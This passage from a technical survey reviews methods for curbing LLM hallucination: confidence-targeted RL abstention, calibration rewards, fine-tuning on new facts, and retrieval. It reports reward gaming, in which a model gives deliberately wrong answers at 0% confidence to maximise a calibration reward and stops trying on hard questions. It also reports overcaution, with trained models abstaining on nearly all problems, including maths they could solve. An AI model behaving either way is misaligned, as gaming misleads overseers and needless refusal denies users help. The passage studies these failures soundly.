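An application can make an uncertain claim vaguer instead of deleting it. For example, "March 1985" can become "1985" or "the 1980s", which is less informative but more likely to be true. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) studies this trade-off on SimpleQA, using 100 samples per question from Llama-3-8B. The researchers split the questions at random into two equal halves with the same mix of names, dates and numbers, then used one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. This is the right way to check the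 mathematics, but it guarantees that the labelled and new questions are similar, which they may not be in a real application.

Suppose two-thirds of the labelled questions are easy and a third are hard, and the filtered answers contain no false claims 95% of the time on the easy ones and 50% of the time on the hard ones. The average is the promised 80%, but users with hard questions get much less reliable answers. If a new product reverses the proportions of easy and hard questions, the average falls to 65%. The threshold and the model haven't changed, but a new question's score is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the guarantee no longer applies.

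## Training a model to abstain below a stated confidence

A confidence filter works on answers the model has already written. It would be simpler to state the required confidence in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer, but in the earlier tests many models barely reacted to that number. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) presents RLEC, a method developed mainly at ByteDance for training a single model to follow such a number. The user writes an accuracy target *p* in the prompt, and the model should answer only if it can meet that target.

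### A reward that depends on the target

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt a task many times, gives each attempt a score called a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. Developers need a rule for scoring the attempts, but they don't have to write ideal answers.

The standard reward rule for training reasoning models gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so it encourages guessing, as accuracy-only benchmarks do. RLEC starts from a rule with three outcomes.

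| Outcome | Reward | Reward when *p* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −*p*/(1 − *p*) | −3 |

This is Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule, used to train the model as well as to instruct it. On average, answering scores higher than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right exceeds *p*, which is 75% in the last column.

A model that followed the rule perfectly would be right in at least a fraction *p* of its answers, and usually more, because *p* is the minimum confidence for each answer, not the average.

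### Why the first attempt failed

Another ByteDance team, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), had already tried this reward in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, calling the method Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT). They drew a random threshold for each training question, stated it in the prompt and trained a small Qwen3 model on maths problems. The model's refusal rate hardly depended on the threshold, and it refused too often even at a threshold of 0, where it should always answer. They attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds at once. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a separate model for each error penalty, arguing that one model lacks the capacity to handle them all.

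He and colleagues found a simpler explanation in the training algorithm, GRPO. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (a measure of their spread). The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. Suppose four of eight responses are wrong and the other four abstain.

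| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Average reward in the group | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −1 | −1 |
| Advantage of an abstention | +1 | +1 |

The penalty is nine times as large at the higher target, but the division cancels the difference. The same happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. If every outcome in a group is the same kind, every advantage is zero. The value of *p* has some effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare and became rarer as training went on.

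The best evidence for this explanation is that RLEC stopped working when He and colleagues restored the division. Abstention rates were then nearly the same at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 throughout training. Sampling 16 responses per question instead of eight, which makes mixed groups more likely, did not make ERT work and roughly doubled the computation needed to generate responses.

### RLEC's three changes

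1. **No division.** RLEC still subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example, a wrong answer then has an advantage of −0.5 at the lower target and −4.5 at the higher one.
2. **Smaller rewards at high targets.** Without the division, questions with high targets can dominate training and make it unstable. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − *p*)^*b*. With *b* = 1 and *p* = 0.9, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. The ratio is still nine to one, so the threshold stays at 90%.
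3. **A gradual shift.** RLEC raises *b* steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The large early penalties teach the model to distinguish targets, and the smaller later ones keep training stable.

The third change, shifting *b* gradually, has weaker support than the first. With *b* fixed at 1, the model failed to distinguish the targets, and with *b* fixed at 0, its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. But with *b* fixed at 0.5, the model complied with the targets slightly better at the end of training than it did with the gradual shift. He and colleagues preferred the shift mainly because it preserved more accuracy, especially on AIME, a set of hard competition problems. They trained each version only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

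*UCPO* (2026) proposes normalising the rewards for uncertain responses and definite answers separately, and adjusting the reward for uncertainty during training.

### What the trained model does

He and colleagues trained the model on 15,000 maths problems and 15,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, in which each question comes with eight paragraphs that include both, one or neither of the two needed to answer it. One prompt in ten had a target of 0, and the rest had random targets up to 0.9.

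They then tested a model with 4 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. With RLEC, as the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy among answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from roughly 26 to 10 and right answers from roughly 55 to 41. Models trained with the standard reward, ERT or a fixed penalty behaved almost the same at every target.

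The model therefore responds to the target but doesn't always meet it. A user who asks for 90% accuracy gets 81%, so the error rate is nearly double what they requested. Results also vary widely between subjects. The next table gives the model's accuracy when it has to answer, and its average shortfall from the target, in percentage points, across ten targets from 0 to 0.9.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, 4B model | Shortfall, 4B model | Accuracy, 30B model | Shortfall, 30B model |
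|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 92.2% | 0.0 | 94.8% | 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | 70.5% | 0.0 | 78.6% | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 19.8% | 9.0 | 27.3% | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA | 67.6% | 1.0 | 66.6% | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (four science subjects) | 67.4% | 1.5 | 76.7% | 0.2 |
| GPQA | 36.2% | 15.7 | 47.1% | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience | 14.2% | 25.9 | 20.0% | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 4.8% | 38.1 | 8.3% | 36.8 |

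The 9.0 on AIME probably comes from how He et al. treat abstention, not from overconfidence. They count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, so a model that met every target up to 0.8 and then declined every question at 0.9 would get exactly 9.0.

The shortfalls on factual recall are real. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, a model whose answers were right 8% of the time at every target would have a shortfall of about 38 points. RLEC reduced errors there by making the model abstain more, but the remaining answers were hardly more reliable. Reaching 90% would have been extremely difficult, because if only 5% of a model's answers are right, a filter has to pass right answers at about 170 times the rate of wrong ones to make 90% of the delivered answers right. On SimpleQA-Verified, AA-Omniscience and GPQA, the 4B model would have scored better over the ten targets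 by never answering.

On AIME problems, by contrast, the model's behavior changed when the target moved by only one percentage point. As the target rose from a low level, the model at first withheld many wrong answers and almost no right ones. Models trained to abstain were also nearly as accurate as those given standard training when the target was 0. Across all the benchmarks combined, the 4B model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after standard training, and the 30B model got about 64% with either kind of training.

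### Rewards without a target in the prompt

Three related methods differ in what they reward and in what a developer can adjust after training. In the table, *c* is a confidence score between 0 and 1.

| Method | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer | Adjustable after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | Nothing built in |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − *c*)² | Not a separate outcome | −*c*² | Threshold on stated confidence |
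| CalibraRL | 1 − 0.5(1 − *c*)² | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1 − 0.5*c*² | Nothing built in |
| RLEC | (1 − *p*)^*b* | 0 | −*p*(1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1) | Target in the prompt |

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which corresponds to a permanent confidence target of 50%. It trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. When Llama-3.1-8B answered these questions from retrieved documents, its wrong answers fell from 43.5% of questions to 19.4%, and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Part of that gain comes from training on the task at all. A version that treated abstentions as errors got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, so the choice of reward reduced right answers by 3.7 per 100 questions and wrong answers by about 20. Without retrieval, TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% on average across four benchmarks, while right answers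 fell from 32.1% to 31.0%.

RLCR trains a model to give a confidence score with each answer, and subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward for correctness. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-7B in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. On HotpotQA, the calibration error was 3 points, compared with 37 after standard training, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On maths, the calibration error was 10 points, compared with 26. Although the HotpotQA scores were well calibrated, their AUROC was only 0.69, so a filter based on them would miss many errors.

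RLCR's reward can be derived from RLEC's. If the model answers whenever its confidence reaches the target, then averaging RLEC's reward with *b* = 1 over every target from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives RLCR's reward exactly. RLCR therefore trains for all the targets at once and leaves the choice of threshold to the application.

He and colleagues compared the two directly. At 30 billion parameters, RLEC had a smaller shortfall on the pooled questions (0.1 points against 2.5) and a better score after penalties. At 4 billion, RLCR had the better score. RLEC's shortfall was much smaller there too (1.3 points against 9.0), but this comparison is misleading, because the 9.0 again suggests that RLCR met the lower targets and delivered no answers at 0.9. At the same coverage, the 30B models had similar error rates. RLEC allows finer control, because RLCR's confidence scores were all multiples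 of 0.1. With RLCR, however, an application can change the threshold without generating the answer again.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer from retrieved documents, giving each model five Wikipedia passages per question. The reward penalises errors more when the average token probability is high, and it makes the value of abstaining depend on the model's other attempts at the question. An abstention earns about 0.44 if three sampled answers in the same group are all wrong, and loses 0.44 if all three are right, because the model could probably have answered.

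The next table averages results over three question sets. The shares of right and wrong answers follow from the published scores.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, prompt only | 32.9% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, TruthRL | 42.2% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 39.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 38.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CalibraRL | 40.0% | 19.2% |

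For Qwen, CalibraRL gave more right answers and fewer errors than TruthRL. For Llama, it lost about one right answer for each error it removed compared with TruthRL, so it is the better choice only if an error does more harm than a right answer does good. It also reduced calibration error by 30.8% on average compared with the untrained models.

### How much the choice of reward matters

A reward that includes only RLCR's confidence term, with nothing for being right, can teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose. The model can get the maximum reward by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, because that confidence is perfectly accurate. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that this happens in practice. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, they report that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way got almost every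 question wrong.

Adding a point for a right answer helps only if the confidence term isn't too large. If that term counts double, a model with a 30% chance of answering correctly scores an average of −0.12 for an honest attempt with 30% confidence, but 0 for a deliberate error with 0% confidence. Under RLCR's original weighting, the honest attempt scores 0.09, so it beats the deliberate error. In the experiment, accuracy on hard HotpotQA questions was 21.0% with a reward for correctness alone and 9.6% with the doubled term. On easy questions, it was 62.7% and 53.0%. The model had apparently stopped trying on questions it was likely to get wrong. Accuracy barely fell on one maths dataset but dropped to nearly zero on another.

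Rewards that Tan and colleagues had proved safe from this trick mostly gave similar accuracy, though one did much worse on the second maths dataset. They differed more in whether they left the model overconfident or underconfident. A developer should therefore first rule out rewards that encourage deliberate errors, then choose among the rest by which bias is less harmful. The experiments used models with only about 2 to 4 billion parameters. A sound reward also isn't sufficient, since ERT and the version of RLEC with *b* fixed at 0 use the same one, but the model learned from it only under RLEC.

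### When the model abstains too much

Abstaining is easy to learn and always avoids the penalty, so training can produce a model that only abstains. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model 1 point for solving a maths problem, 0.4 for abstaining and 0 for an error. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to abstain on every training problem. Once a model almost never attempts an answer, it produces almost no correct answers for training to reinforce.

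GracefulRL instead maximises a weighted sum of the logarithms of two probabilities, that of success and that of avoiding an error. A logarithm falls steeply near zero, so training pushes the model harder to succeed as success becomes rarer. With this change, the same model solved 21% of the training problems and abstained on 58%.

Arora and colleagues also trained one model to follow five levels of caution, described in phrases such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". On AIME, a 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers to 79.1% of problems at the boldest level and 8.9% at the most cautious, while the share it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Errors fell this much with so few correct answers lost partly because the model had little chance of solving many of the problems. The paper appeared in the same month as RLEC, which weakens He and colleagues' claim to be the first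 to control abstention this way. However, GracefulRL's users choose a level of caution, not a numerical accuracy target.

Whether a model abstains too much also depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Wei and colleagues tried giving TruthRL half a point for abstaining and concluded that this made the model too cautious. On CRAG, right answers fell from 56.6% to 50.5%, while wrong answers fell only from 19.4% to 15.8%. This lowers the model's score at the error penalty of 1 they used. But half a point for abstaining corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, or an error penalty of 3 when abstaining scores zero. At that penalty, the more cautious model scores higher, with 3.1 points per 100 questions compared with −1.6.

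### Transfer to new subjects

A model trained to abstain on one kind of question may also abstain on other kinds that it could answer. Wei and colleagues tested this with R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to copy "I don't know" responses to questions it can't answer. After training on CRAG, the model abstained on 91.3% of the maths problems in GSM8K, and the share it solved fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. A model trained with TruthRL abstained on only 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

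Improvements in calibration carry over only partly to other datasets. After RLCR training on HotpotQA, the average calibration error on six other datasets was 21 points, compared with 40 before training and 46 after standard training. On HotpotQA itself, the error was 3 points. Wu and colleagues, after abandoning ERT, used essentially the same reward as RLCR to train a 4-billion-parameter model on maths. On SimpleQA, the model's confidence scores became better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70), and its calibration error fell from 82 points to 46, but its accuracy stayed near 6%.

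CalibraRL's results varied even between sets of factual questions. A Llama model trained on TriviaQA gave more right answers than wrong ones on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, but slightly more wrong than right on HotpotQA. So a developer can't assume that a model that meets a target on its training questions will also meet it on users' questions.

### Access to the weights

All these methods change the model's weights, so a developer needs an open-weight model or a provider willing to run the training. A company that only sends prompts to a closed model has to rely on instructions, repeated answers or a separate filter. Training also needs many questions whose answers a program can check. RLEC used 30,000 questions and made five passes through them, generating eight responses per question each time, for a total of 1.2 million responses. CalibraRL used 10,000 questions and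 four graphics processors. Once trained, the model needs only one call per answer, which makes training more attractive for applications with heavy traffic.

The models in these experiments have at most 30 billion parameters, and their limited knowledge can matter more than their skill at abstaining. RLEC's 4B model answered about 5% of SimpleQA-Verified correctly when it had to answer, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the original SimpleQA correctly without any special training. For questions like these, a developer would probably do better to filter the answers of a stronger closed model than to train a small one that would decline nearly all of them.

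## Fine-tuning on domain knowledge: an experiment with known and unknown facts

Developers also fine-tune models to make them better in a particular field. A hospital might train one on its clinical guidelines, or a bank on descriptions of its accounts. The aim may be to teach the model facts, to teach it a format and vocabulary, or to train it to favor claims it can support and express uncertainty. Training for accuracy or caution can reduce hallucinations, but teaching a model new facts can make it hallucinate about facts it learned earlier.

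### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

The best-known test of this is *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024). They used PaLM 2-M, a Google model from 2023, and short questions based on Wikipedia facts, such as where a place is or who founded a company. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different prompts. They recorded the greedy answer and 16 random samples for each prompt, and used these answers to sort the facts into four categories.

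| Category | Greedy answers | Random samples |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not needed |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not needed |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right |

They then built training sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers. The share of Unknown facts ranged from none to all, and the rest came from the other three categories. They compared stopping training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked with stopping after 50 epochs (passes through the training data), by which time the model had memorised almost all of it.

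### What happened to the other facts

The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on test questions peaked when it had learned most of the known facts in the training set and few of the Unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model learned the rest. When half the training set was Unknown facts, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

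To check that the Unknown facts were responsible, Gekhman and colleagues removed them and trained on the rest. Removing them made little difference when training stopped early, but after 50 epochs the model trained without them was clearly more accurate. The Unknown facts therefore did almost no harm until the model learned them.

They also trained models on one category at a time. The table gives accuracy on all test questions, which is low throughout because the test includes many facts the model never knew.

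| Training facts | Stopped early | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The damage is clearest on test questions about HighlyKnown facts, which the original model had answered correctly every time. The model trained only on Unknown facts got 95.6% of these right when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 epochs. Training worked best with facts the original model answered correctly only some of the time, perhaps because it strengthened recall of facts the model could otherwise miss.

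Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a linear formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

Here *K* is the number of Known facts the model has learned to answer in training, as a share of the training set, and *U* is the same for Unknown facts. If half the set is Unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.2 points, which matches the fall from 43.0% to 38.8%. For kinds of question not seen in training, the coefficient of *U* was −3.0. So learning where unfamiliar places are can also cause errors about who founded a company, though the effect is about a third as large.

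Stopping training early avoids most of the damage, but only because the model hasn't yet learned the new facts. It therefore suits developers who want to teach the model a format, but not those who want it to learn the facts.

### Replications on newer models

PaLM 2 is now an old model, but the result doesn't seem limited to it. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that fine-tuning on well-known facts made models more accurate, while fine-tuning on poorly known ones made them miss questions they could otherwise answer.

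Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. For the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the drop.

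With real data, it is hard to be sure which facts a model has already learned. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, avoided this problem by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and degree subject. They taught a Qwen model the facts about 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions about either those people or the rest. When every training question about one attribute, such as degree subject, concerned people the model had not learned about, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people it had learned about.

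The mix of known and unknown facts within a topic mattered more than the total number of unknown facts. A few unknown facts did severe harm if the training set had no known facts of the same kind, and much less if it did. This is a risk for a company that wants to add a small catalogue of its own products, since the model may know no facts of that kind beforehand. Dang and colleagues trained for only three epochs by default, so a short training run isn't a reliable safeguard. They confirmed their key results on models with up to 32 billion parameters, which are probably still far smaller than frontier models.

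### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan and colleagues tested three explanations. The first is that the model learns to guess, because every training example rewards an answer even when the model hasn't learned the fact. The second is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts displace old ones. The third is interference, in which learning about one name changes what the model has stored about similar names.

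In one experiment, researchers trained a model on between 1,000 and a million invented locations, each assigned to a real country. Some had names like "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, the name-like locations lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the codes never lowered it by more than about 4. If the model had lost accuracy because it learned to guess or ran out of capacity, both kinds should have done similar damage.

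The damage also grew with similarity. Replacing parts of each location's name with random code gave two intermediate kinds of location. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 points for the intermediate kinds, and 10.3 points for full names.

A simplified model of memory explains the pattern. Suppose the network represents each place as a list of numbers, *k*, and gives each country a score for that place. Training it to place Bergadena in Greece then changes Milan's score for Greece by roughly

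η × *c* × (*k*<sub>Bergadena</sub> · *k*<sub>Milan</sub>)

where η is the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model), *c* depends on the answers involved, and the dot measures how much the two lists overlap. For a random code the overlap is small, so Milan is hardly affected. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once Greece's score overtakes Italy's. This is more likely if there are many similar new names, if the learning rate is high, or if Italy was only narrowly ahead to begin with. Kaplan and colleagues treat the account as qualitative. It predicts which facts will suffer more, but not by how much.

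Dang and colleagues looked at attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input affects the next token. After learning unknown facts, their model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the rest of the question. Errors then spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 17–19% on reworded tasks that shared most of their words with the training task, even when the meaning was different, compared with 6–7% on tasks with different wording, even when the meaning was the same.

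It is less clear that the shift in attention causes the errors. Forcing the attention layers to keep producing similar outputs reduced the errors, but Kaplan and colleagues found that a model forgot just as much when they froze its attention layers and trained only its other layers. The damage therefore doesn't require changes to the attention layers themselves. The two results are compatible, because attention can still shift when the frozen layers receive different inputs.

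### Limiting the damage

Kaplan and colleagues tried two remedies, which suit different aims. If the developer only wants to teach a format, they can train the attention layers and freeze everything else. The model then learns how to answer but picks up almost none of the new facts. If the developer does want to add facts, they can use self-distillation:

1. Train the model for one epoch on facts it already knows, so that it learns the format.
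2. Save a frozen copy.
3. Continue training on all the facts, with a penalty whenever the model's token probabilities move away from those of the copy.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | At least 93% | About 91% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, known facts only | None included | 95.8% |

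Self-distillation takes more computation, because the frozen copy has to process the training examples too. Simpler ways of keeping the model close to its starting point, such as penalising changes to its parameters directly, left accuracy on known facts at 78–84%.

These training sets are artificial, and the effect was smaller on ordinary data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 instruction-following examples. Accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, but rose to 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% when they trained only the attention layers. Another model compared the responses with a reference and preferred Qwen's in 38.8% of cases before training, 50.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after training only the attention layers. Self-distillation therefore looks like the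 best choice for this kind of training, at least on a small model.

Dang and colleagues used a simpler remedy, saving some known facts for the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Even 5% gave a clear improvement. Mixing the same examples in at random worked less well. A developer who tries this should check that the model can still recall the new facts after the final stage.

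Training on a specialist vocabulary can have side effects beyond forgotten facts. *Med-HEAL* (2026), a study of errors in medical models, reports that BioMistral, which was fine-tuned on biomedical text, often produced unrelated biomedical information and couldn't follow an instruction to point out mistakes. This is a single observation about a small model, and its short context window may have contributed to these failures.

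### Fine-tuning against retrieval

Instead of fine-tuning a model to supply facts, developers can give it the relevant documents. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, a 2023 Microsoft paper by Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, compared the two approaches using 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the US between August and November 2023. These events came after the training data cutoff of all three models tested. For fine-tuning, the researchers continued training each model on the relevant Wikipedia text, either unchanged or with ten paraphrases of each passage. Retrieval used the same text.

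| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the articles | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Fine-tuned with paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Original model with retrieval | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Fine-tuned with paraphrases, plus retrieval | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

Retrieval worked much better than fine-tuning, and it was less effective when the model had been fine-tuned first. Training on paraphrases helped because a model that has memorised one sentence may still be unable to answer a question about it. Accuracy kept rising as paraphrases were added, up to the ten used, so more might have raised it further.

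The test favoured retrieval because GPT-4 had written each question from a passage that the search could find. On school and college subjects such as anatomy and prehistory, where the questions matched the searchable passages less closely, retrieval alone still beat fine-tuning alone in 28 of 30 comparisons, but usually by a much smaller margin. On anatomy, for example, Mistral 7B scored 55.6% with neither method, 57.0% after fine-tuning and 68.1% with retrieval.

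### A medical test with the opposite result

In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) found that fine-tuning helped but retrieval didn't. He tested two of Google's 4-billion-parameter models on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models were the general-purpose Gemma 3 and MedGemma, which Google adapted from it for medicine. Each model answered the questions with and without three passages retrieved from a collection of explanations written for a different medical exam.

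| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Answers retrieval corrected | Answers retrieval spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% | 156 | 145 |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% | 124 | 148 |

The difference between the models is statistically significant, but neither effect of retrieval is. Retrieval changed whether the answer was right on more than a fifth of the questions, but it corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

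The two studies differed in both their questions and their fine-tuning. Ovadia and colleagues asked about events the models had never encountered, and the search could find a passage containing the answer. Buskila's questions describe a patient and require a diagnosis or the next step, which takes reasoning as well as facts, and the retrieved explanations may not have covered the case. A large company created MedGemma by adapting a model to medical text and images, whereas Ovadia and colleagues trained for at most five epochs on a set of Wikipedia articles. A hospital that trains a model on a few hundred pages of its own guidelines should probably expect a result closer to that of Ovadia and colleagues.

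Poor searches may also have contributed. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts judged only 22% of the top 16 retrieved passages relevant, and for nearly a third of questions the search found nothing relevant. Models gave less factual and less complete answers with this retrieval than they did without it. Better selection of passages helped, but the gain over using no documents was generally smaller for more capable models.

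Neither Ovadia and colleagues nor Buskila measured hallucinations directly. Since the models had to pick an option, a wrong choice is similar to a confident error, and by that measure MedGemma reduced errors from about 54% of questions to 47%. But these answers don't show how often a model would invent a dose or a reference when writing freely. Hassan (2025), in *Optimizing Medical Question-Answering Systems*, examined unsupported content in medical answers, using fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Falcon with retrieval. He reports a reduction of about 60% but credits it to the retrieved evidence, so we can learn little from it about fine-tuning.

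### Training on a model's more accurate answers

Fine-tuning has a better record when it teaches a model to choose among things it can already say. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, did this for short biographies and answers to medical questions, without any human labels:

1. A Llama model writes several answers to each question (ten per biography, six per medical question).
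2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into factual claims.
3. A checker scores each answer by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports.
4. For every pair of answers to the same question, the program marks the one with the higher score as preferred.
5. Training makes the preferred answers more probable and the others less so, using a method called direct preference optimisation.

Ten answers per person make 45 pairs, so 296 people yielded up to 13,320 training pairs. Tian and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't need Wikipedia. It turns each claim into a question, samples 20 answers from the model and scores the claim by the share of samples that give the most common answer. This method is close to semantic entropy and, like it, misses errors that the model repeats every time.

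The table gives the average number of right and wrong facts per answer for versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. "Ordinary fine-tuning" means training on all the sampled answers, regardless of their accuracy.

| Training | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical: right | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Preferences scored with Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
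| Preferences scored by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

With Wikipedia as the reference, the share of medical claims that were wrong fell from 36% to 22%, and the answers contained slightly more correct facts. For each error it removed, the confidence version lost 0.28 correct facts in the biographies and 0.17 in the medical answers.

Human fact-checkers also found that preference training improved accuracy. This suggests that the model didn't just learn to score well on the automatic checker, which was used for both the training data and the results. For the older Llama 1, the human checkers rated 58% of the facts in biographies correct after ordinary fine-tuning and 85% after preference training. For medical answers, the figures were 66% and 84%.

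The gains were much smaller for a model that had already been trained as a chatbot. Starting from Llama-2-Chat, preference training with Wikipedia reduced wrong facts in biographies from 6.4 to 4.1, but only from 5.5 to 5.3 in medical answers. Developers usually start from a chatbot, so these smaller gains are probably the better guide. The training also changed the style of the answers, with GPT-4 judging the Llama 1 version less conversational in 31 of 40 comparisons.

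### Training a model to admit doubt

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, sorted training questions much as Gekhman and colleagues later did, but used the result to train the model to express uncertainty. The model first answers every question in the training set. The program then adds "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model was right, or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The model trains on these examples for one epoch.

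Zhang and colleagues scored the result by average precision, which is higher when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the lead was large only for the biggest model, LLaMA-13B. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, that model scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 without it. For the two smaller models, most of the leads were under one point.

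R-Tuning still trains the model to produce correct answers to Unknown questions, the practice that caused the damage in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. They tried replacing those answers with "I don't know". With a half-Unknown training set, the model then answered 58.7% of test questions when training stopped early and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 epochs it answered 55.6%, still with 61.8% accuracy, so the usual decline with longer training did not occur. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning stopped early, the model gave about 7 fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, or 0.19 right answers lost per error avoided.

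The evidence is mixed on how well this caution carries over to other subjects. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on five datasets at once and found that it also ranked its answers better on a sixth. But in the TruthRL experiments described earlier, R-Tuning on a single set of factual questions made a model refuse most school maths problems. Training on several kinds of question may prevent this. The labels also apply to only one model, because its successor may correctly answer questions that it couldn't. A developer who switches models therefore has to sort the training questions again, or the new model will learn to express doubt about answers it would have got right.

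## What each method misses, and what combining them gains

Semantic entropy misses a wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample, but a second model may recognise the mistake. An application can therefore catch more errors by using several methods, as long as they don't all miss the same ones. Researchers have to run the methods on the same answers to find out whether their misses overlap.

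### Four types of error

Chauhan's *DECK* sorts errors by whether the model's samples agree with each other and whether the model gives its answer a high token probability. This produces four types of error, whose initials spell the name.

| Type of error | Answers in five samples | Token probability | Methods that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Painter, lawyer, poet, judge, painter | High | Comparing samples; a judge |
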